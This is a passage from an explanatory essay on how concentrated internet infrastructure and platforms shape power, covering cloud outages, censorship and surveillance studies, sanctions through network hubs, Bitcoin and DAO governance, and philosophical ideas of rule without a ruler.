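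They restored the record in under three hours, but other AWS services that relied on the database took much longer to recover. The system that starts new virtual machines had such a large backlog that jobs expired before it could finish them. The disruption lasted more than fourteen hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging service Signal stopped working and that Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites and apps had trouble. The outage also affected some AWS customers on other continents, because one AWS product checked credentials in Virginia for users everywhere.

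AWS had plenty of spare machines and three copies of the program that failed. But all three copies ran the same code, and a flaw in how they worked together meant that having extra copies didn't prevent the failure. Baran's grid survived because its stations could find other routes after an attack, but a customer who keeps all its data and programs with AWS has no alternative if AWS itself fails.

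A month later, Cloudflare's systems loaded a faulty internal file, and X, Spotify and OpenAI's services went down or became hard to reach. IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) quotes an apology in which the company called any outage "unacceptable" given Cloudflare's importance to the internet.

In October 2026 a power problem in a single London data centre disrupted 38 Google Cloud services. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that this interfered with British banking apps and court video links, and with card payments across Europe for customers of the financial company Revolut. A failure in Microsoft's email and office services began on 12 November, lasted about a day and reached 74 countries and territories. British police forces could not receive online crime reports, and pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS,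 Google Cloud* (2026). One credit-rating agency estimated the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million.

Attackers caused few of these failures. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, mainly blames software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Outages may also be getting more common. Control Plane, a cloud software vendor, counted 18 major ones at AWS, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. This is weak evidence, because the cloud has more than doubled in size in two years and so has more that can break.

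### The case for large providers

These outages don't show that small providers are more reliable, since newspapers in other countries don't report it when a town's only mail server breaks down. Large companies can pay engineers to watch their systems all night, keep spare data centres and fix a security flaw for millions of customers at once. They can also keep a small charity or newspaper online during an attack that would overwhelm its own machines.

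Sharing one large provider can make failures rarer, but it also makes them hit everyone at once. If a hundred hospitals each run their own mail server, and each server is down one day in a hundred, then on an average day one hospital has no email and its neighbours can help. If all hundred move to a provider that is down only one day in a thousand, each hospital loses email a tenth as often, but they all lose it together and none can cover for another. The large provider is clearly the better choice for a single hospital, but a health ministry has to weigh the rare day when the whole system fails, which no individual hospital has much reason to pay to avoid.

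A customer can limit the risk by keeping a second provider ready. This is expensive, since programmers have to make everything work in two places, and it helps only if the two are independent. Two websites with different hosts may still use the same DNS company.

Concentration is easiest to defend among certificate authorities. Only 45 appear in the Stanford data, and seven account for 98% of the sites. Any authority that a browser trusts can generally issue a certificate for any website, so a careless one in one country could help a criminal impersonate a bank in another. Each additional authority is one more organisation that could make such a mistake, and Habib and colleagues note that many small ones have struggled to meet the operating requirements. But they also cite earlier research suggesting that concentrated power may have led some authorities to break the rules.

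Because there are so few authorities, most countries have none of their own. After several Western authorities stopped serving Russia in 2022, the Russian government set up a replacement. The major browsers never accepted it, and by May 2023 Russia's most visited sites relied more heavily on the seven large global authorities than the most visited sites of any other country in the study.

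## Does the internet strengthen governments or their opponents?

The internet has helped both. Economists have found that it brought Russians out to protest and lowered trust in governments around the world. They have also found that Chinese police use networked cameras and software to prevent unrest. Which side it helps depends largely on who can give orders to the companies that run the network.

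### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

After Russia's parliamentary election on 4 December 2011, videos spread online of people stuffing ballot boxes. On 10 December nearly 100,000 people protested in Moscow, and smaller crowds gathered in more than a hundred other cities. Many of the protesters organised on VK, a social network much like Facebook that about half of Russia's internet users visited every day.

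This does not prove that VK caused the protests, because cities with many VK users might have protested anyway. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) isolates VK's effect by using an accident of the company's history. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 at Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives in their home towns. A city that happened to send more students there in Durov's years therefore got an early lead in VK use and kept it through the network effect. Cities that sent students a few years earlier or later got no such advantage.

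The three economists compared 625 cities, leaving out Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and used only the differences in VK's spread that this accident predicted. They estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

They later discovered that their data had the wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. Their analysis allowed for each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg, and with the right coordinates these two distances were almost perfectly correlated. With both included, the students' home towns hardly predicted VK's spread. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of such a prediction, fell from about 11 to 0.7, and economists usually want at least 10.

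*Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) attributes the failure to the overlap between the two distances and replaces both with driving distances. The estimates then come to about 4.3 percentage points and 18%, though the first could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 11.6 points. These results call for some caution because the new distances were chosen after the old ones had failed. But cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests whichever distances are used, so the evidence that VK had an effect is stronger than the evidence for the size of that effect.

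VK does not seem to have turned people against the government. In cities where it had spread further, the ruling party and its presidential candidates received more votes, if anything, although some of the corrected estimates are barely distinguishable from zero. Weeks before the election, people in those cities were also less likely to say in a survey that they were ready to protest. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly helped people who were already angry to act together. The effect was larger in big cities, where it is harder to organise a crowd. Among big cities, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, so protesters benefited from having most people on one network.

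A dominant network also gave the government a single company to pressure. The Federal Security Service asked Durov to block opposition groups and protest pages, some of which had more than 30,000 subscribers. He refused, arguing that users would move to foreign competitors such as Facebook. In 2014 he had to sell his shares, and he lost his post as chief executive after refusing to block the accounts of Ukrainian revolutionaries. The protest movement had declined long before then. Police clashed with demonstrators in May 2012, prosecutors charged more than 30 activists, and the movement had achieved nothing tangible to keep people coming.

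### Mobile internet and trust in government

The Russian evidence covers only one country and one use of the internet, organising protests. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with data on the spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks, the first that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. Because 3G reached different regions at different times, the researchers checked whether opinion changed more in regions where coverage had grown faster than elsewhere in the same country.

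In an average region, 39% of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but little else, had no such effect. The researchers also checked the result using lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks, especially in poorer countries. Regions with frequent lightning got 3G later, and confidence in government fell less there.

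But where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on confidence. People in those countries still got online as coverage spread, so the likely explanation is that they found less political news online. Where the internet was uncensored but the government controlled newspapers and television, confidence fell more than average. Governments that censor may differ in other ways that explain these results, but the pattern fits the idea that people lost confidence because they learned something new.

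Some of what people learned online was true. When actual corruption cases came to light, people's opinion of their government's honesty fell markedly in regions with full 3G coverage but hardly changed in regions without it. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised confidence in government. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false news contributed to lower confidence elsewhere.

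Governments also lost votes because people had less confidence in them. Across 102 elections in 33 European democracies, a decade of 3G growth lowered the ruling parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populist ruling parties lost votes too. The internet therefore seems to have weakened whoever was in office, which helps the opposition but doesn't necessarily strengthen democracy.

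### Governing the internet through local companies

Barlow argued in 1996 that governments had no means of enforcing their laws online. The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu replied in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that a government rarely needs to reach the person who publishes something, because it can act against intermediaries between that person and the reader, such as internet providers, search engines and banks. Many of these have offices, equipment or staff in the reader's country, so the government there can order them to block a page, remove a search result or refuse a payment, and can fine them or arrest their employees if they don't.

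Their leading example is a French case against Yahoo. In 2000 two anti-racist groups sued the company because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, although French law banned the display of such goods. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were. The judge asked three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses, and closer to 90% if it also asked their nationality. He ordered Yahoo to block French visitors from seeing the goods or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo's French subsidiary had assets that a court could seize, and in January 2001 Yahoo banned the goods from its auctions altogether.

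About 10% of French visitors might still have got round such a block. Goldsmith and Wu don't think this is a serious objection, because ordinary laws also work without stopping everybody. A drinking age is still useful even if a shop sells alcohol to a few teenagers. A government usually achieves its purpose if it makes the forbidden thing inconvenient enough that most people give up.

Governments can use the same method against political opponents. Before Russia's election in September 2021, supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny offered an app that told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Russian officials threatened to prosecute local employees of Apple and Google, which are based in California but had staff in Moscow. Both companies removed the app from their Russian stores as voting began.

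### What Chinese censors remove

China has built the largest system of this kind. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014) estimated that China had about 200,000 censors, some working for the government and others inside social media companies. They read posts and decide by hand which to delete.

It is hard to learn what censors are looking for by collecting published posts, because this misses anything a website held back before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore wrote their own posts for *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. Their assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 Chinese sites and wrote 1,200 different posts, according to PDEL's project summary of the same title. They assigned the types of post to the accounts at random, so that differences in treatment came from the posts and not from the people who wrote them, then checked from computers around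 the world which posts appeared. The team also set up a social media site and hired Chinese firms to help run it, which let them see censorship from a website owner's side.

Sites routinely published criticism of the state, its leaders and their policies. They were much more likely to censor posts that might get people to act together, such as posts about a protest, whether those posts supported or opposed the government. King argues that this contradicts the earlier belief that censors mainly suppress criticism.

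The result fits the Russian evidence. VK brought people into the streets without making the government less popular, so a government that feared protest would have had more reason to block the event pages than the complaints. Criticism may be useful to the leaders in Beijing, because they can learn from it which local officials people hate. But the experiment was done before Xi Jinping's government tightened its control of the internet, and censors may remove more criticism now than they did then.

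### Facial recognition and later unrest

Censorship makes it harder for protesters to find one another, and surveillance helps the police find them. Facial recognition cameras can pick out people in a crowd and compare their faces with a database. Chinese police forces have bought a great many of these cameras.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether purchases of facial-recognition software followed unrest and whether they worked. The study combined news-based records of 9,267 incidents of local unrest with nearly 3 million government contracts (ScienceBlog, *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*). Places that had unrest bought more of the software in the following three months, and they also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police forces that had bought more of the software later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled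 desk jobs.

Showing that the software prevented anything is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might find more protests in places with more cameras even if the cameras worked. The economists therefore looked at the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but is outside the police's control. On days when the weather favoured unrest, places where the police already had more of this software saw a smaller increase in unrest. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests that the smaller increase was not simply due to these places being richer or more modern.

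The records of unrest come from news reports, so if police who buy facial recognition also become better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent fall in unrest may be due to less reporting. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that the purchases helped the companies. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. It had also become three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys software to control protest may therefore also be funding the development of later versions.

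### Internet shutdowns

Governments that cannot filter or watch the internet precisely can turn it off. They order internet providers to withdraw their route announcements, or mobile companies to switch off data in a city or region. On the night of 27 January 2011, Egypt's main providers withdrew nearly all of their routes within minutes, and most of the country stayed offline for five days. The government could do this because a handful of companies carried almost all of Egypt's traffic and depended on the state for their licences.

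The digital-rights group Access Now recorded 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries in 2023. Myanmar, with 85, and India, with 84, accounted for more than half of the 2024 total. Access Now counts a few hours without mobile data in one Indian district as one shutdown, the same as a long national blackout. It also includes cuts that armies impose in wartime and cuts that education ministries impose to stop cheating in exams. The total is therefore a better measure of how often authorities cut access than of how much harm the cuts do.

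Shutdowns stop card payments and hospital systems as well as protest groups, and they can anger people who had taken no interest in politics. Egypt's government fell two weeks after its internet blackout began. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) that the blackout helped spread the protests beyond Tahrir Square in Cairo, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves and gathered in their own neighbourhoods.

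### Weaponized interdependence

A shutdown works only inside a government's own territory, but some states can also use the network against people and governments abroad. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks tend to develop large hubs, for much the same economic reasons that web hosting is concentrated, and most of the hubs are in a few rich countries. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. It can also order the hub to refuse service to an opponent, which they call the chokepoint effect.

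American surveillance is a clear example of the panopticon effect. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the US government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme called PRISM, under which the National Security Agency obtained data from nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Because people abroad had already sent their messages to American companies, the agency could obtain them without planting spies in each country.

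The best-known case of the chokepoint effect is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. When a bank in Tehran wants to pay one in Frankfurt, it sends the instruction through SWIFT, which holds no money itself, and the two banks then adjust their accounts. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, while members of the US Congress were threatening to punish the cooperative if it did not act. The banks could still use couriers, telephones or intermediaries in other countries, but these were slow and expensive, and Iran had trouble collecting payment for its oil.

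Farrell and Newman add that a state can use a hub on its territory only if its laws let officials give the hub orders and its administration can enforce them. American officials had decades of experience with financial sanctions, which partly explains why the United States has used this power so much.

On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft held a 49% stake. Neither India nor the United States had done so. A few days later Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, pointing out that it had paid for its licences, and Microsoft soon restored the service. The European Union had no authority over Nayara in India, but Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe and evidently did not want to risk breaking European law. The US government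 gained similar power over the International Criminal Court's suppliers by sanctioning the court's prosecutor in 2025 and the court itself in 2026.

The power weakens when states use it often. Russia and China have built alternatives to SWIFT, though far fewer banks use them. In all these cases, a known government or company made the decision and could reverse it, so none of them amounts to control without a ruler.

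### Conditions that favour each side

Ownership matters because a government can put more pressure on some companies than on others. In 2020 The Moscow Times' *Russia's Mixed Censorship Model Is a Boon for Online Activism* described Russia as a country where the state controlled the traditional media heavily but left the internet comparatively free. The government has since tightened its control of the internet considerably. It blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, and from September 2025 it required sellers to install a messaging app called MAX on new phones. MAX comes from VK, whose owners and managers were by then close to the state. Durov could resist in 2011 partly because his users could leave for Facebook, and that threat is much weaker now that Facebook is blocked.

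Foreign ownership protects an opposition only while the company can bear the consequences of refusing the government's demands. Apple and Google gave in to the Russian government over Navalny's app because they had employees in Russia. A company with no staff or income in a country has less to lose, but blocking its service also does the government less harm.

A government's ability to filter the internet depends on what people are already used to. Most Chinese users have domestic replacements for the foreign sites they cannot reach, and may hardly notice what is missing. Suddenly blocking a site that people already use is riskier. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users installed software to get round the block, which also gave them access to Facebook, Twitter and other sites that had been blocked for years. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access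 to Censored Information* (2018), by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, documents this effect.

Nepal's government made a worse mistake on 4 September 2025, when it ordered providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, for not registering with the authorities. Four days later, young people already angry about corruption protested, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day.

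In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), which draws on her time among protesters in Egypt, Turkey and the United States, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that protesters who want more than a resignation need an organisation that lasts. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, toilets and a sound system. This tedious work taught them to settle disagreements and make decisions together, and it showed politicians that the marchers could also run a boycott or an election campaign. A movement that fills a square within days of a Facebook post has had no such practice. When the government offers talks or changes its tactics, nobody has the authority to answer, and the movement often falls into what Tufekci calls a tactical freeze, repeating the one thing it knows how to do.

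In Russia in 2012, crowds kept returning to the same demand for fair elections while prosecutors picked out activists one at a time. A movement without formal leaders has an advantage, because the police cannot end it by arresting a committee. This may be enough to stop a particular law or bring down a weak government. It helps much less in a struggle of several years against a state that can watch the organisers and wait for everyone else to go home.

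Thousands of protesters in Nepal tried to make decisions on Discord, a chat service. After debating there, they backed Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, as interim prime minister in an informal poll. She took office on 12 September after talks that also involved the president and the army. The Discord server was open to almost anyone with an account, including people outside Nepal, and its moderators had no mandate from voters. Karki's main task was to hold an election within six months, and protesters who wanted seats in parliament would need parties and candidates.

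## Do systems built to have no centre stay that way?

Governments control much of the internet by giving orders to companies, so some programmers have built services that need no company in the middle. The best known is Bitcoin, a digital currency that has run since 2009 without a bank. Others include organisations whose members vote through software, and social networks spread over many independent servers. In most of them, a few participants now do most of the work or cast most of the votes, though they usually have less power than the owner of an ordinary platform.

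### How Bitcoin works

Digital files are easy to copy, so digital money needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A bank does this by keeping the only official record of who owns what. In Bitcoin, thousands of computers called nodes each keep a copy of the record, and a contest decides who may add to it.

To pay someone, a user signs a payment with a secret key and sends it to other nodes, which check that the signature is valid and the coins are unspent. Computers called miners collect recent payments into a block. Each block also contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, which links them into a blockchain. To add a block, a miner keeps changing a number in it until a calculation on the block gives a result below a target, and no known method is faster than guessing. About every ten minutes, one miner succeeds first, adds the block, and receives new bitcoin and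 the users' fees, as Világgazdaság's *Így bukik meg a Bitcoin legfontosabb ígérete a számok tükrében* (2026) explains.

Anyone can mine without permission. If two versions of the chain exist, nodes follow the valid one with the most computation behind it. To erase an old payment, an attacker would have to redo the computation for the block containing it and every later block, faster than all the other miners combined add new ones.

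Bitcoin miners join pools because mining alone brings an unpredictable income. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the network's computing power would find a block about once every two years, and would have a one-in-three chance of finding none in the first two, but she has to pay for electricity every month. If she joins a pool that finds 36 blocks a day and shares the rewards, she earns about the same on average, minus a fee, but gets a steady income. Bitcoin's rules can't prevent pooling. *Lattice* (2026), the design paper for another cryptocurrency, concedes that any two miners can privately agree to split their rewards.

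In early October 2026 the largest pool, Foundry USA, had 26.6% of Bitcoin's computing power, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. AntPool had 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, for a combined 64% among the three. In May 2017 the six largest pools together had about that share, according to *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) by the Bitcoin developer b10c. The true concentration may be higher, because several small pools were sending their miners almost the same blocks as AntPool and were probably passing on AntPool's work under their own names.

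### What could a majority of miners do?

A pool normally chooses which payments go into a block, while its members' machines do the guessing. If the three largest pools worked together, they could refuse someone's payments and ignore any block that included those payments, because their own chain would grow fastest. They could also buy something, wait for delivery, and then replace the latest blocks with a version in which they had never paid. b10c notes that even a pool with 40% of the network's computing power would have about a 50% chance of outpacing everyone else over six blocks. Sellers commonly wait six blocks before treating a large payment as final.

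But they could not spend other people's coins without the owners' keys, or award themselves extra bitcoin. Nodes check every block against the rules and reject an invalid one, no matter how much computation went into it. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Five Pools Dominate Bitcoin Mining. Who Decides Whether Your Payment Gets Through?* (2026) points out that pools also depend on machines that mostly belong to other people, who can switch to another pool. In June 2014 the pool GHash.io briefly passed 50% of Bitcoin's mining power. Many miners left, and the pool promised to stay below 40%.

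In August 2026 a dispute tested who can change Bitcoin's rules. Some users wanted to limit how much non-payment data people could store in blocks. Their proposal, BIP-110, needed 55% of blocks to signal support over two weeks, but only 2.5% had done so in the previous period. On 8 August its supporters' nodes began to reject blocks that did not signal support, which split the chain in two. CVJ.CH's *Bitcoin-Spaltung durch BIP-110 friert nach zwei Blöcken ein* (2026) reports that the new chain stopped after two blocks. The large pools kept mining the old chain and did not attack the new one, and no major exchange announced support for the new chain.

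The rebels then changed the mining puzzle so that they no longer needed Bitcoin's specialised machines, and started again on a separate chain. CryptoPotato's *Ripple CTO Emeritus* reports that a critic called this an attack on Bitcoin, and that one supporter replied, "Nobody was forced to follow us". The rebels could leave easily, but they had difficulty taking Bitcoin's users, and therefore its value, with them.

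### Who votes in a DAO?

Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, can store and run programs as well as record payments. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses them in place of managers. Its members hold tokens, which they can usually buy on a market, and each token normally carries one vote. Members might vote to pay a programmer or change the interest rate on loans, and in many DAOs the contract carries out the decision automatically.

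Most DAOs count votes by token, so the rich have more votes. One vote per person would be fairer, but one person can open a thousand accounts, and a blockchain cannot show that they all belong to her. Phenomenal World points out that stopping this would require an authority to check identities, which DAO designers wanted to avoid.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. A smaller study by Feichtinger and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025), found that in 17 of 21 systems, fewer than ten participants had control.

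Some of this concentration comes from rules meant to protect the vote. Thirty-six of the 48 DAOs require holders to register their tokens before voting, and on average only 21% of the tokens in members' hands are registered. Many of the unregistered tokens are in exchange accounts, where their owners can't easily use them to vote.

Another rule makes voters lock up their tokens, so that nobody can buy a large number, vote to empty the treasury and sell them the next day. Pahari and colleagues found no such attack on any DAO that used it. But in Curve, a DAO that runs a currency exchange, members must lock their tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many instead give them to a company called Convex, which locks them permanently and gives the members a substitute they can sell at any time. The members keep most of the profits, but Convex gets their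 votes and now holds 53% of all the votes in Curve.

Members can also delegate their votes to someone who has time to study the proposals. They often choose from a website that can list delegates by voting power, so delegates who already have many votes are the easiest to find. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) compared what members of 14 DAOs wrote in discussion forums with how delegates had behaved, and found that members' votes often went to delegates who did not share their priorities.

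### The attack on The DAO

One of the first of these organisations was called The DAO. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and its members planned to vote on how to invest it. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

The code had a mistake. When a member withdrew her share, the contract sent the money before reducing her recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this with a program that responded to each payment by requesting another. Because the balance had not yet been updated, the contract paid again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was not theft because the code had allowed it.

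The DAO's rules locked the money in a separate account for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a new version of the software. It moved the ether to a contract from which investors could recover it. In an informal poll weighted by ether held, 87% favoured the change, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most miners adopted the change. Those who objected continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money.

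People had overruled code that was supposed to be final, which they could do because code has no effect unless people run it. No constitution specified who could make this decision. The developers had great influence because they wrote the software and users trusted them, but they could not force the miners to install it. In 2022 Ethereum's developers coordinated an even larger change, replacing mining with a system in which people put up ether as security for the right to add blocks. Nottingham counts this effort as centralised, although most people thought it harmless.

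### Email, Mastodon and Bluesky

A federated service consists of separately run servers that exchange messages under common rules. Email is the oldest large example. Spam gives large email providers an advantage, partly because filters use the sending server's past behaviour to assess a message. A new server has no record, so filters may block its mail, and it cannot build a good record if its mail is not delivered.

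Large email providers can set rules for everyone else. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required anyone who sends their users more than about 5,000 messages a day to prove where the messages come from and to make unsubscribing easy. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in 2025. The rules are sensible and reduce spam, but a few companies made them, and a newsletter publisher who disagrees has little choice but to comply.

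A provider can also leave a federation. Nottingham gives the example of XMPP, a standard that lets users of different chat services message each other. Many of the largest services that adopted it chose not to connect to the others.

Mastodon is a social network similar to Twitter that runs on thousands of servers, each with its own administrator and rules. Aravindh Raman and colleagues found in 2019 that the largest 5% of servers had about 90% of the users. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, another team followed about 136,000 people who moved to Mastodon and found that 96% of them had joined the largest quarter of servers. Newcomers often don't know how to choose a server, and in 2023 Mastodon's developers made their own server, mastodon.social, the default in their app. This made joining easier and gave the largest server another advantage.

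Bluesky, which began as a project at Twitter, is much more concentrated. Its design lets users keep their posts on a server of their choice and move to another without losing their followers. But in 2025 Bluesky's own company still hosted more than 99% of its accounts, which numbered over 35 million. That August the company blocked its app in Mississippi because of a state law on age checks. The block did not cover other people's apps for the same network, so some users could still connect, but most people used the company's app.

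### Informal leaders

None of these systems has an owner in the ordinary sense, but someone still has to write the software, settle disputes and decide which changes to consider. The American feminist Jo Freeman described a similar problem in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970. Many women's liberation groups had rejected leaders and formal rules. Freeman argued that any group develops a structure over time, whether or not it wants one. In a group without official leaders, she wrote, a few friends who also meet outside it talk things over beforehand, listen to one another more than to anyone else, and in effect make the decisions.

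Freeman did not think these friends were conspirators. She objected that newcomers could not find out how the group made decisions, and that members could not remove leaders nobody had appointed. She thought informal groups worked well for talking about personal experience but badly for organised political work. She recommended giving people specific tasks by democratic vote, making them answer to the group, and rotating the jobs so that no job came to belong to one person.

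Her argument fits blockchains well. Pahari and colleagues cite research showing that a small group both proposes and carries out most changes to Ethereum's rules. During the dispute over BIP-110, Luke Dashjr, a developer who supported the new limits, lost his position as an editor of Bitcoin's collection of proposed changes over an alleged conflict of interest. Ordinary users don't elect these editors. Users can refuse to install new software, but most have neither the time nor the knowledge to judge it.

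The media scholar Nathan Schneider, whom Nottingham quotes, concludes that "decentralized technology alone does not guarantee decentralized outcomes." He asks designers to state which part of a system they want to decentralise, and to borrow older political methods such as the separation of powers. A DAO might, for example, let token holders control the budget while an elected committee hears complaints. This would give the DAO an official centre of power, but members would know who belonged to it and how to replace them.

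### What do these systems achieve?

They make it easier to leave. Someone who leaves Facebook has to start again elsewhere, while a Mastodon user can move to another server and take her followers with her. Miners can leave even faster. Glassnode's *The Decentralization Spectrum* (2026), a joint report with the investment firm ARK, estimates that a miner with 1% of Bitcoin's computing power could switch it off in about 30 seconds. Withdrawing a similar share of the ether that secures Ethereum could take weeks in a crisis. (ARK invests in cryptocurrencies, so it has an interest in how people see them.)

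These systems are also harder to censor. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it. In 2011 WikiLeaks began to accept bitcoin, which those companies could not block. But people mostly convert bitcoin to ordinary money through exchanges, which a government can give orders to.

Finally, no single party can change the most important rules. The clearest example is Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that mixes many people's money to hide where it came from. Its developers gave up the ability to change its main programs in 2020. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Many companies stopped dealing with it, but nobody could switch it off. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that the unchangeable programs were not property that the Treasury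 could sanction, because nobody could own or control them. Prosecutors could still charge the people who had written the programs, and courts in the Netherlands and the United States convicted two of them.

Control without a ruler requires more than a rule that nobody can change. People must also be unable to contest the rule or leave without severe hardship. Bitcoin doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who dislikes its rules can sell their coins and use a bank. Businesses in El Salvador had to accept bitcoin from 2021, but only because the government required it, and the government dropped the requirement in 2025.

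The condition is easier to meet on a small scale. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many Ethereum accounts relied on, locking up about 514,000 of other people's ether. The owners proposed a change like the one that had rescued The DAO's investors, but it did not win enough support. Ethereum has no body they can appeal to, leaving would not recover their money, and no person or organised group can release it alone. They lost only money that they had chosen to put there. The same kind of rule would restrict people far more if their wages and the ownership of their homes depended on it, though a government could still forbid employers and land registries from using such a system.

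## Can people be dominated when nobody dominates them?

The owners of the ether stuck in Ethereum since 2017 have lost the use of their money, and no person or organised group can give it back. Most people would call this bad luck. Domination would be worse, and philosophers disagree about whether rules, markets or programs can dominate people as a master would when there is no master. The word "domination" comes from the Latin *dominus*, the master of a slave, so a master seems to be part of its meaning. Yet writers have worried for nearly two centuries about power that nobody in particular seems to hold.

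### Tocqueville and Arendt

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued that despotism in a democratic country would be mild. He imagined a crowd of similar people, each absorbed in family and small pleasures, under an immense government that looks after their security and manages their affairs. Its many small, uniform rules seldom force anyone to act, but they constantly hinder people, who eventually lose the habit of deciding for themselves.

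Tocqueville thought that people would put up with this because they elect the government, and so see themselves as controlled by the people as a whole rather than by one man or class. He doubted that elections would help much, since citizens who had stopped running their own affairs would be bad at choosing who should run them. Nobody in his mild despotism wants to oppress, but it still has a ruler, because a central state makes the rules and could repeal them.

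The political theorist Hannah Arendt went further. In a passage from *On Violence*, quoted in The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence* (2013), she added bureaucracy to the traditional list of governments by one person, by a few and by many. She called it "rule by Nobody" because a complicated system of offices governs and no one in it is responsible. She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the worst tyranny, since there is "no one left who could even be asked to answer". The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) explains that she had in mind thousands of people doing the jobs their offices assign them. For example, a clerk might refuse a permit because of a rule written by an official who has since retired, and that official's successor might deny responsibility for it.

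In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Arendt called this "a tyranny without a tyrant". She thought it helped explain the student revolts of the 1960s, because people who have nobody to argue with are more attracted to violence.

Arendt exaggerated somewhat. A minister or a parliament can usually change the rule that the clerk applies, and a court may overturn his decision. People can therefore have nobody to complain to, which was Arendt's concern, even though somebody could stop the whole arrangement. Control without a ruler also requires that nobody can stop it.

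*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) applies Arendt's ideas to programs that sort job applications. An applicant can try to persuade a human recruiter or demand an explanation, but trying to persuade a program makes no sense. She can only guess which details count in her favour and change her application to match. The company may keep the criteria secret to prevent this, and may not understand how the program reached its result. The program also gets no feedback about the people it rejects, so it can't detect when it was wrong about them.

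### A worker and five scoring programs

Suppose a warehouse worker wants to leave her job, and five other employers are within reach of her home. Each uses its own program to score applicants, and a manager considers the score along with the rest of the application. All five programs have learned from their companies' records that people with a long gap between jobs tend to quit early. The worker once spent two years caring for her father, so all five rank her low, and all five managers hire someone else. The companies haven't consulted one another, and none knows the others have turned her down. One rejection would have done her little harm, but after five she has to stay in her job.

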